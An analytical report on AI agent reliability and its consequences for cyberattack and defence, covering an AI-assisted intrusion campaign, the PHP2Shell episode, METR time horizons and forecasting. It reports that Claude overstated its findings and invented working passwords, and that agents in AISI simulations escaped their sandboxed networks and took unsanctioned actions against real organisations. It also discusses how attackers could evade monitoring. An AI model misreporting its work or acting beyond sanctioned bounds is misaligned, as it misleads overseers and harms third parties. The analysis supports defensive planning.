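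Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign still had value because checking took little time. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours for every two to ten minutes of human work. Even at one hour of Claude's work for every ten minutes of human work, one person could have overseen six such jobs at once.

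Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity and ended it by banning the accounts over the following ten days. Every intrusion depended on one company's model, so they could all fail for the same reason. All these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude.

### Half a year later, for anyone

An attacker can avoid that kind of detection by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. On either estimate, defenders have roughly half a year to prepare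 before attackers can run similar models without supervision. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open-weight models would match the large gains of April 2026.

Open-weight models are also cheap. A run that costs $85 with Opus 4.5 costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

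For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If failures had no consequences and were independent, 71 attempts with a 0.5 percent chance each would give about a 30 percent chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt with a 30 percent chance. But V4-Pro may not have even a 0.5 percent chance on AISI's network, where it got less far than an older closed model that had never finished. More attempts do not help if the model cannot do one of the required steps.

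Detection also makes it less useful to run many cheap attempts. If the defender notices one failed run in ten and then shuts the attacker out, a model that succeeds in 0.5 percent of runs eventually gets in only 5 percent of the time, however many runs the attacker can afford, compared with 81 percent for a model that succeeds in 30 percent of runs.

### Operations with one chance

Some attacks need high reliability even if nobody is watching. An attacker may get only one chance, because the first use of a secret flaw reveals it. Sabotage may also have to happen at a fixed time, such as during a military strike. If an army needs ten systems to fail in the same hour and can attack each one only once, a 90 percent reliable method disables all ten 35 percent of the time, and a 99.9 percent reliable method does so 99 percent of the time.

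A government may also want to disable one facility without harming others that use the same software. If each operation has a 1 percent chance of spreading beyond its target, a government that carries out 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one accident. At 0.1 percent per operation, the chance of at least one accident is 10 percent.

Current AI agents do not stay within bounds that reliably. AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during 122 runs with seven models, agents had gone beyond its simulated networks and taken action against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 distinct unsanctioned actions, by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and no known real-world harm. At most 16 percent of runs went out of bounds, since some may have included several of these actions.

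Newer models are not necessarily easier to contain. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Criminals with many targets may not care where the damage goes, so early gains in reliability are likely to help them first. States planning precise sabotage have more to gain from later improvements, such as from 99.9% to 99.99%.

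### A hundred false alarms for each attack

A defender has to cover every opening, so a company whose 1,000 systems each have an independent 99.9 percent chance of being secure has only a 37 percent chance that all of them are. Once an attacker is inside, the arithmetic favours the defender, who needs to notice only one of the attacker's steps. A monitor with an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each step would catch a 32-step attack 97 percent of the time.

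The monitor also has to avoid flagging ordinary activity. Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack, the monitor catches every attack, and an analyst takes ten minutes to examine each alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is real | Analyst time per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,667 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 17 hours |
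| 0.01% | 10 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% | 20 minutes |

A detector that is right about 99.9 percent of harmless events still raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. A company with a million events a day would need 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts to examine all the alarms. Human reviewers tend to stop looking carefully when so few alarms are real.

False alarms set a minimum level of reliability. If examining an alarm costs $10 and catching an attack saves $50,000, the company can afford about 5,000 alarms per attack. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, a detector with a false alarm rate above 5 percent would cost more than it saves, even if it never missed an attack. Extra nines are worth very different amounts in catching attacks and in avoiding false alarms. Raising the share of attacks caught from 90 to 99.9 percent finds 11 percent more attacks, while cutting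 the false alarm rate from 10 to 0.1 percent removes 99 percent of the wasted work.

The same problem arises when defenders look for flaws in their own software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, received five reports of flaws from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says one report described a real but minor flaw and the other four were false. When earlier searches have left few flaws to find, even a good tool can produce mostly false reports. The maintainers nevertheless thought there were few false reports. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a person doesn't have to check.

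### Finding flaws first

Defenders can also benefit from an unreliable flaw-finder, because a search that finds nothing costs only money. AISI tested its own research platform with several models, and for less than £150 one of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack used a chain of five steps to exploit a misconfiguration, and a routine review would probably have missed it.

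In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of serious flaws found at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that a better model may not be the main cause, because Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use and earlier models could already find many flaws.

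Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, repeats Drew Breunig's argument that defenders have to outspend attackers if more spending keeps finding more flaws. This may be too pessimistic where both sides use similar models. Such models are likely to find and miss the same flaws, so a defender who searches first fixes many of the flaws the attacker would have found. Curl fits this explanation, since other AI tools had searched its code before Mythos Preview did.

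Searching for vulnerabilities before attackers do helps defenders only if users install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to see where the vulnerability is, so the time between publication and installation becomes more dangerous as turning fixes into exploits gets cheaper.

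### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders had to manage that interval for much of the web. The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, developed working exploits that could let an outsider run programs on a server. Calif alerted the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest hosting companies received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

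Some attackers probably already knew about PHP2Shell. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October Cloudflare, a company that filters internet traffic, had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, traced attempts to 1,187 internet addresses over five days. CrowdSec found no mass exploitation, which it attributed to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation.

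*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) cites one security firm that had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. The most serious known case was a campaign that another firm, Dream, attributed to a suspected Chinese group using AI tools. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers gained root access to 25 servers and breached a network affiliated with the US government.

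| Stage of the campaign | Number of devices |
|---|---|
| Firewalls found on the internet | About 19,000 |
| Gave their software version | About 5,000 |
| In the chosen countries and running a suitable version | 240 |
| Broken into | 25 |
| Belonged to a network affiliated with the US government | 3 |

Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 breached firewalls rather than 25 servers. By either count, the attackers broke into about 10 percent of the 240 devices on their list, which was enough to get into a government-affiliated network and steal login details. A method that worked 99.9 percent of the time would have given them about ten times as many devices, but they concentrated on three of the devices they had breached.

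By 27 October the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but the feared mass attacks had not occurred (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). In November researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*). On 3 December Irei (2026) was still asking, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the response had been an overreaction, which suggests that there had been no wave of break-ins by then.

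Whittaker credits both the early fixes and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit, so we can't tell from the episode how much harm the fixes prevented. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October. If a million of them were vulnerable and someone published an exploit that worked on 10 percent, attackers could break into 100,000. The number of victims would be proportional to the exploit's reliability, but it could rise from almost none to 100,000 within days, because every attacker could use the exploit as soon as it was published.

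## How reliable AI agents are and how well benchmarks can tell

A firm about to drop its reviewers, or an attacker on a monitored network, needs to know how often an AI agent fails at a particular kind of work. In the earlier examples, the decision usually depended on reliabilities between about 93 and 99.99 percent. Benchmarks for agents mostly report success rates well below that range, where failures are common enough to count. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR publishes it for probabilities of 50 and 80 percent.

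### From human working time to a horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. The people are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might finish sooner.

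Each agent then attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The curve puts the agent's chance of completing a task of length t at 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), where T is the 50 percent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then reads off the task lengths where the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

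*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives these as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, which implies that b is about 0.81. Both figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November 2026. METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its older tasks, so it added much longer tasks, whose human completion times are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. METR's original study,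 published in early 2025, found a doubling every seven months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

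Estimates also vary with which tasks happen to be chosen. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace, so it matters less for following the trend than for deciding what to delegate today.

### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

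In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, its hazard rate is constant and its 50 percent horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would complete half of the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. This pattern would arise if a task consisted of many steps that must all succeed.

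Under this model, the horizon at reliability p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of T, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Ord's curve fitted the early data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

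People did not follow the half-life pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would have completed only 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, an arithmetic error that understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

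Gus Hamilton then re-analysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of lifetimes. The chance of success is 0.5^((t/T)^k), where the shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's curve, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The values of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the value for people is 0.37. Newer models have much longer horizons, but their k has hardly changed.

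For a given 50 percent horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on long tasks but a lower one on short tasks. Suppose an agent and a person both have a 50 percent horizon of two hours, and the person has the lower k. On an eight-hour task, the agent succeeds 20 percent of the time and the person 31 percent. On a 72-second task, the agent succeeds 96 percent of the time and the person 88 percent. Few professionals fail one in eight easy, minute-long tasks, so the human curve is probably inaccurate for very short tasks.

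METR's curve is called log-logistic when plotted against time rather than the logarithm of time. The table applies all three curves to GPT-5, using its published 50 percent horizon. The Weibull column assumes k = 0.6, and the log-logistic column also uses the published 80 percent horizon.

| Required reliability | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
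| 80% | 44 min | 25 min | 21 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

At 80 percent reliability, the log-logistic and Weibull curves give roughly the same horizon. At 99 percent, the Weibull horizon in the table is a quarter of the log-logistic one, while in Hamilton's fits, as reported by Ord, it is only a twentieth. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the curves are fitted. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible in advance, but regards the 99 percent horizon as deeply uncertain.

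A falling hazard rate also does not necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the curves compare success on tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a task an agent failed. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent then completes 44 percent of two-hour tasks and 38 percent of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard rate would predict a fall from 44 to 20 percent. Ord pointed out this possibility in 2025.

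METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never completed another third. This suggests that the pattern comes at least partly from a mix of tasks that are easy for the model and tasks that are hard for it. A user who can recognise the easy tasks can therefore get far higher reliability than the curve implies.

### Three hundred tasks for every length

The log-logistic and Weibull curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data are. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven language models. Telling them apart would require tasks so short that an agent almost always succeeds. On a 29-second task, the log-logistic curve in the table gives GPT-5 a 99 percent chance of success, and the Weibull curve gives it 97.7 percent. Over 300 such tasks, the expected number of failures is three under the log-logistic curve and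 seven under the Weibull, so a tester who saw five could not tell which curve was right.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers on METR's original study, estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which agrees with the rule of three. Repeat runs of the same task would not count towards the 300. If each band covered a doubling in length, ten bands would cover one minute to 17 hours and require about 3,000 tasks. The largest set in the published re-analyses has 228.

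Kwa's other condition is that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks are faulty. If 2 percent have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent scores 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon is zero. The same faults barely affect a 50 percent horizon, since they lower a score of 50 percent to 49 percent. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time.

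Longer horizons have eased that last problem. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and the curves have kept their shapes, its 99 percent horizon is about 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate, 9 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 2 minutes on the Weibull, and it is practical to write tasks of any of these lengths.

Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty in this range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found this by re-analysing results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Outside this range, difficulty rose almost linearly with that logarithm. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours,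 although both are tenfold gains.

Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a slightly better model can have a far longer horizon, and so can a model that is no better but had a few lucky runs. A 99 percent horizon that rose from 3 to 30 minutes might look like a breakthrough in reliability but reflect very little progress. Fithian's flexible curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

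When asked for a 99 percent horizon, METR replies that it would probably show a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the original study. This reasoning holds if each new model lowers the hazard rate by the same factor on tasks of every length, since all the horizons then grow at the same pace. Hamilton's finding that k has stayed roughly constant supports this.

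The agreement between the published trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both from one curve with only two adjustable parameters. If a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80 percent horizon even though the model does no worse on short tasks. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a shape parameter, k, similar to that of other agents, even though its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon was average. Hamilton's fits end with that model, so they can't show whether the shape has changed for GPT-6 Astra or later models.

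Even if the 99 percent horizon grew at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon, its level would still be uncertain. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50 percent horizon with a constant hazard rate, 29 months after with the log-logistic curve, and 37 months after with the Weibull. The choice of curve therefore changes the estimated wait for an agent that can do an hour's work with 99 percent reliability by up to 15 months.

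### Work without an answer key

All these horizons come mainly from tasks that a program can grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

METR's November update included some work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is harder where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses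 a new direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the results. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a model after training. They completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A manager who saw only a benchmark average across these kinds of work would learn little about whether to trust an agent with any one of them.

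*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with METR's trend. METR had not measured every model, so Naam used Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores to reconstruct the leading 80 percent horizon on 1 September 2026, and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work inside OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the estimate for Google, which is about 9 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because the companies' data describe weaker models than the reconstruction does. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

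The OpenAI figures also suggest that success falls more gradually with task length in real work than on METR's tasks. If agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 percent horizon is probably a little under three hours, or roughly 14 times Naam's 80 percent horizon. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon. An agent that fails many short tasks and completes many long ones would produce this pattern, though the comparison is rough because the two OpenAI figures may come from different mixes of work.

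Some of those failures may not be the agent's fault. Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks. If a fifth of requests are impossible as written, no agent can reach 80 percent reliability at any task length, so every agent's measured 80 percent horizon is zero. A person given the same request might ask what the sender meant or explain why it can't be done. The failure still hurts the firm, whoever caused it, so Naam's horizons may be a fair guide to what the firm can leave unattended. But they may understate what the agent can do with clear instructions.

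The choice of pass mark can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. A model can therefore average 82 percent and have a reliability of zero, if success means producing a report that needs no further changes. The two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, despite the 17-point difference in their average grades.

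### Right once and right every time

Researchers can also measure reliability directly by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University score agents on the four parts of their broad definition of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety). They find that reliability in this sense has risen more slowly than accuracy. Their study predates GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

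One of their scores measures whether an agent gets the same outcome each time. If the agent completes a task with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is one half, the runs agree half the time by chance, so the group rescales the score to be 0 at that level and 1 for perfect agreement. This gives their corrected formula, (2p − 1)². The last column of the table gives pass^5 for comparison.

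| Chance of success per run | Two runs agree | Consistency score | Five runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.96 | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score, which makes some sense because its failures are easy to avoid. The score drops once the agent starts to succeed sometimes, and is still well below perfect when it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a new model always completed the third of tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and otherwise performed the same, average accuracy would rise by 33 percentage points but average consistency would not change.

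Slow growth in this score therefore does not show that agents' dependability has barely improved. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether an agent will do a job every time, because it gives no credit for consistent failure. The objection applies only to the consistency formula. The group's other dimensions cover things that pass^k misses, such as whether an agent's low stated confidence is a useful sign that it may be wrong.

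*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests consistency directly. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, they averaged 86 percent. Grading a set of answers instead of a single answer therefore raised the failure rate from about 3 to 14 percent.

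If the variants are as easy as the originals, the models were right every time on 86 percent of the questions and about 79 percent of the time on the rest. Most of their mistakes were therefore on questions they could usually answer. If the errors are independent, retries or votes should help more on these questions than on METR's two-hour tasks, many of which GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve and don't show how often it fails on easy ones. Their own test may overstate that failure rate for many uses, because they chose questions that a model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An agent that reads only text could be considerably more reliable than 86 percent on equally easy work,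 while one that has to read charts or click through a screen may stay near that level even with extra reasoning.

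## Forecasting danger from benchmark trends

METR's trend measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. Someone planning to do harm has a particular job in mind, and the reliability they need depends on how bad a failure would be for them. To forecast danger from the trend, a forecaster has to name the harmful use and what counts as one job, estimate how bad a failure would be for the user, and calculate the reliability at which the use becomes worthwhile. The forecaster then has to estimate when the trend will reach that reliability for jobs of that length.

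Suppose a criminal gang and a spy agency both want an AI agent to break into networks and copy files, a job that would take a human expert an hour per intrusion. If caught, the gang would lose as much as nine successful intrusions bring in, so the agent is worth using only if it is more than 90 percent reliable. The agency, if caught, would expose a secret method worth 999 successful intrusions, so it needs more than 99.9 percent reliability. How long after the gang would the agency start using the agent?

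### Two more nines

All three curves fitted to METR's data depend only on the ratio of a job's length t to the agent's 50 percent horizon T. The wait for agents' success rate on a given job to rise from one level to another is the number of times T has to double, multiplied by the doubling time, so it is the same for jobs of any length.

If the hazard rate is constant, a system completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), where T is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Each doubling of T halves the logarithm of that probability. Since ln(0.9) is 105 times ln(0.999), raising the success rate on a given task from 90% to 99.9% requires T to grow 105-fold, which takes 6.72 doublings.

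On the log-logistic curve, each doubling of the time horizon adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average amount at roughly 0.6. The log-odds are 2.20 at 90 percent and 6.91 at 99.9 percent, so rising from one to the other takes about 7.85 doublings (4.71 / 0.6).

The Weibull curve replaces t/T with (t/T)^k. With k = 0.6, it takes 11.20 doublings, which is 1/0.6 times as many as with a constant hazard rate.

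| Curve | Growth needed in the horizon | Doublings | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 105-fold | 6.72 | 24 months | 47 months |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 231-fold | 7.85 | 28 months | 55 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2,350-fold | 11.20 | 40 months | 78 months |

The two values of 0.6 are on different scales. A slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to b = 0.87 in the log-logistic formula, which is slightly steeper than GPT-5's 0.81. With b = 0.87, the wait would be 30 months. In 2025, Ord estimated that each further nine of reliability would take two years, with horizons doubling every seven months and a constant hazard rate. At the current pace, each further nine would take one year.

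The starting date depends on the current horizon. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, its 90 percent horizon is between 1.7 and 6.1 hours, depending on the curve, so the gang could already use it for one-hour jobs. The agency would have to wait 15, 22 or 37 months from that model's release. These estimates rest on three doubtful assumptions: that the curve keeps its shape, that the trend holds steady, and that software tasks are a fair stand-in for breaking into networks.

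### One task and the average of many

METR's curves average over many tasks, and a mix of easy and hard ones can mimic a falling hazard rate, as Ord pointed out. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a log-logistic curve with b below 1 is compatible even with a hazard rate that rises within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. No amount of extra data on single runs could rule this out.

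The hazard rate within a task matters to anyone forecasting a single harmful task. If every task has a constant hazard rate, and doubling the horizon affects a task the same way as halving its length, then each task's success rate rises from 90 to 99.9 percent in 24 months, even if the average over all tasks takes 28 months.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much success depends on the task and how much on luck. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs that, within one family of models, implies a hazard rate that rises during a task, with a Weibull shape of about 1.6. At that shape, a single task would need only 4.2 doublings, or 15 months, to become reliable. A particular attack may therefore become reliable sooner than the average curve suggests, and that curve can't be used to predict when.

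It is also risky to assume that an agent does the first hour of a long operation as well as it does a separate one-hour job. In each of four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao found that doubling the number of requested steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the shorter and longer versions shared. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists that the models had to read, so it may be smaller on tasks where the instructions don't grow with the work.

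### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

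Measured time horizons had not yet passed the forecast. METR estimated the new Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the best model in January had managed about five hours, and ten months of progress remained. In the notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra calculates the horizons that doubling times from different periods would have implied for the end of 2026.

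| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, close to the slowest of these trends, and raised the result slightly. According to Faisal's account of METR's November results, recent models complete tasks about a working week long. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low, the March guess may prove too high, and the trend since 2024 came closest. The comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer tasks.

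For the spy agency, choosing the wrong doubling time would matter more than choosing the wrong curve. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven nearly doubles every wait, while replacing a constant hazard rate with the Weibull curve lengthens it by two thirds.

The trend also rests on little data for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

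Horizons may also stop being meaningful as they grow. Cotra points out that people routinely divide a year-long project among several workers but can hardly divide an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. On the Weibull curve, an agent would be 99.9 percent reliable on one-hour jobs only once its 50 percent horizon reached 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time human work. Few indivisible tasks are that long, so nobody could check the forecast by measuring the horizon.

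### Work that isn't software

METR compared trends across nine benchmarks, with data from 2025. Time horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a gap of that size equals a delay of 19 to 24 months.

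Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, going from 90 to 99.9 percent reliability would take 11 years, even under a constant hazard rate. A forecaster who used the software trend for a harmful task that depends on physical skill could be wrong by most of a decade.

The slope also varies between benchmarks. In some, such as those that involve answering questions about videos, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. METR generally left out benchmarks with a slope below 0.25, because a horizon means little there. With a slope of 0.25, going from 90 to 99.9 percent reliability would take almost 19 doublings of the horizon, so even a rapidly growing horizon would make models more reliable only slowly.

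### Early, sudden or late

People draw three conflicting conclusions from benchmark trends. The first is that danger lags behind benchmark scores, because serious uses need high reliability. The second is that danger arrives suddenly, because steady progress reaches a range where small gains in reliability add a lot of value. The third is that danger comes early, because people who misuse these systems tolerate failure, retry and choose easy targets.

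A single trend can produce all of these results. The table follows an agent that starts with a 1 percent chance of completing a harmful job, and it assumes that attempts are independent. With METR's slope and the current doubling time, the agent's log-odds of success rise by 0.6 every 3.6 months, or 2 a year.

| Years from the start | One attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | Ten successes in a row | Worth using if a failure cancels 999 successes |
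|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | practically 0 | No |
| 1 | 7% | 76% | practically 0 | No |
| 2 | 36% | over 99.9% | 0.003% | No |
| 3 | 80% | practically 100% | 11% | No |
| 4 | 96.8% | practically 100% | 72% | No |
| 5 | 99.6% | practically 100% | 96% | No |
| 6 | 99.94% | practically 100% | 99.4% | Yes |

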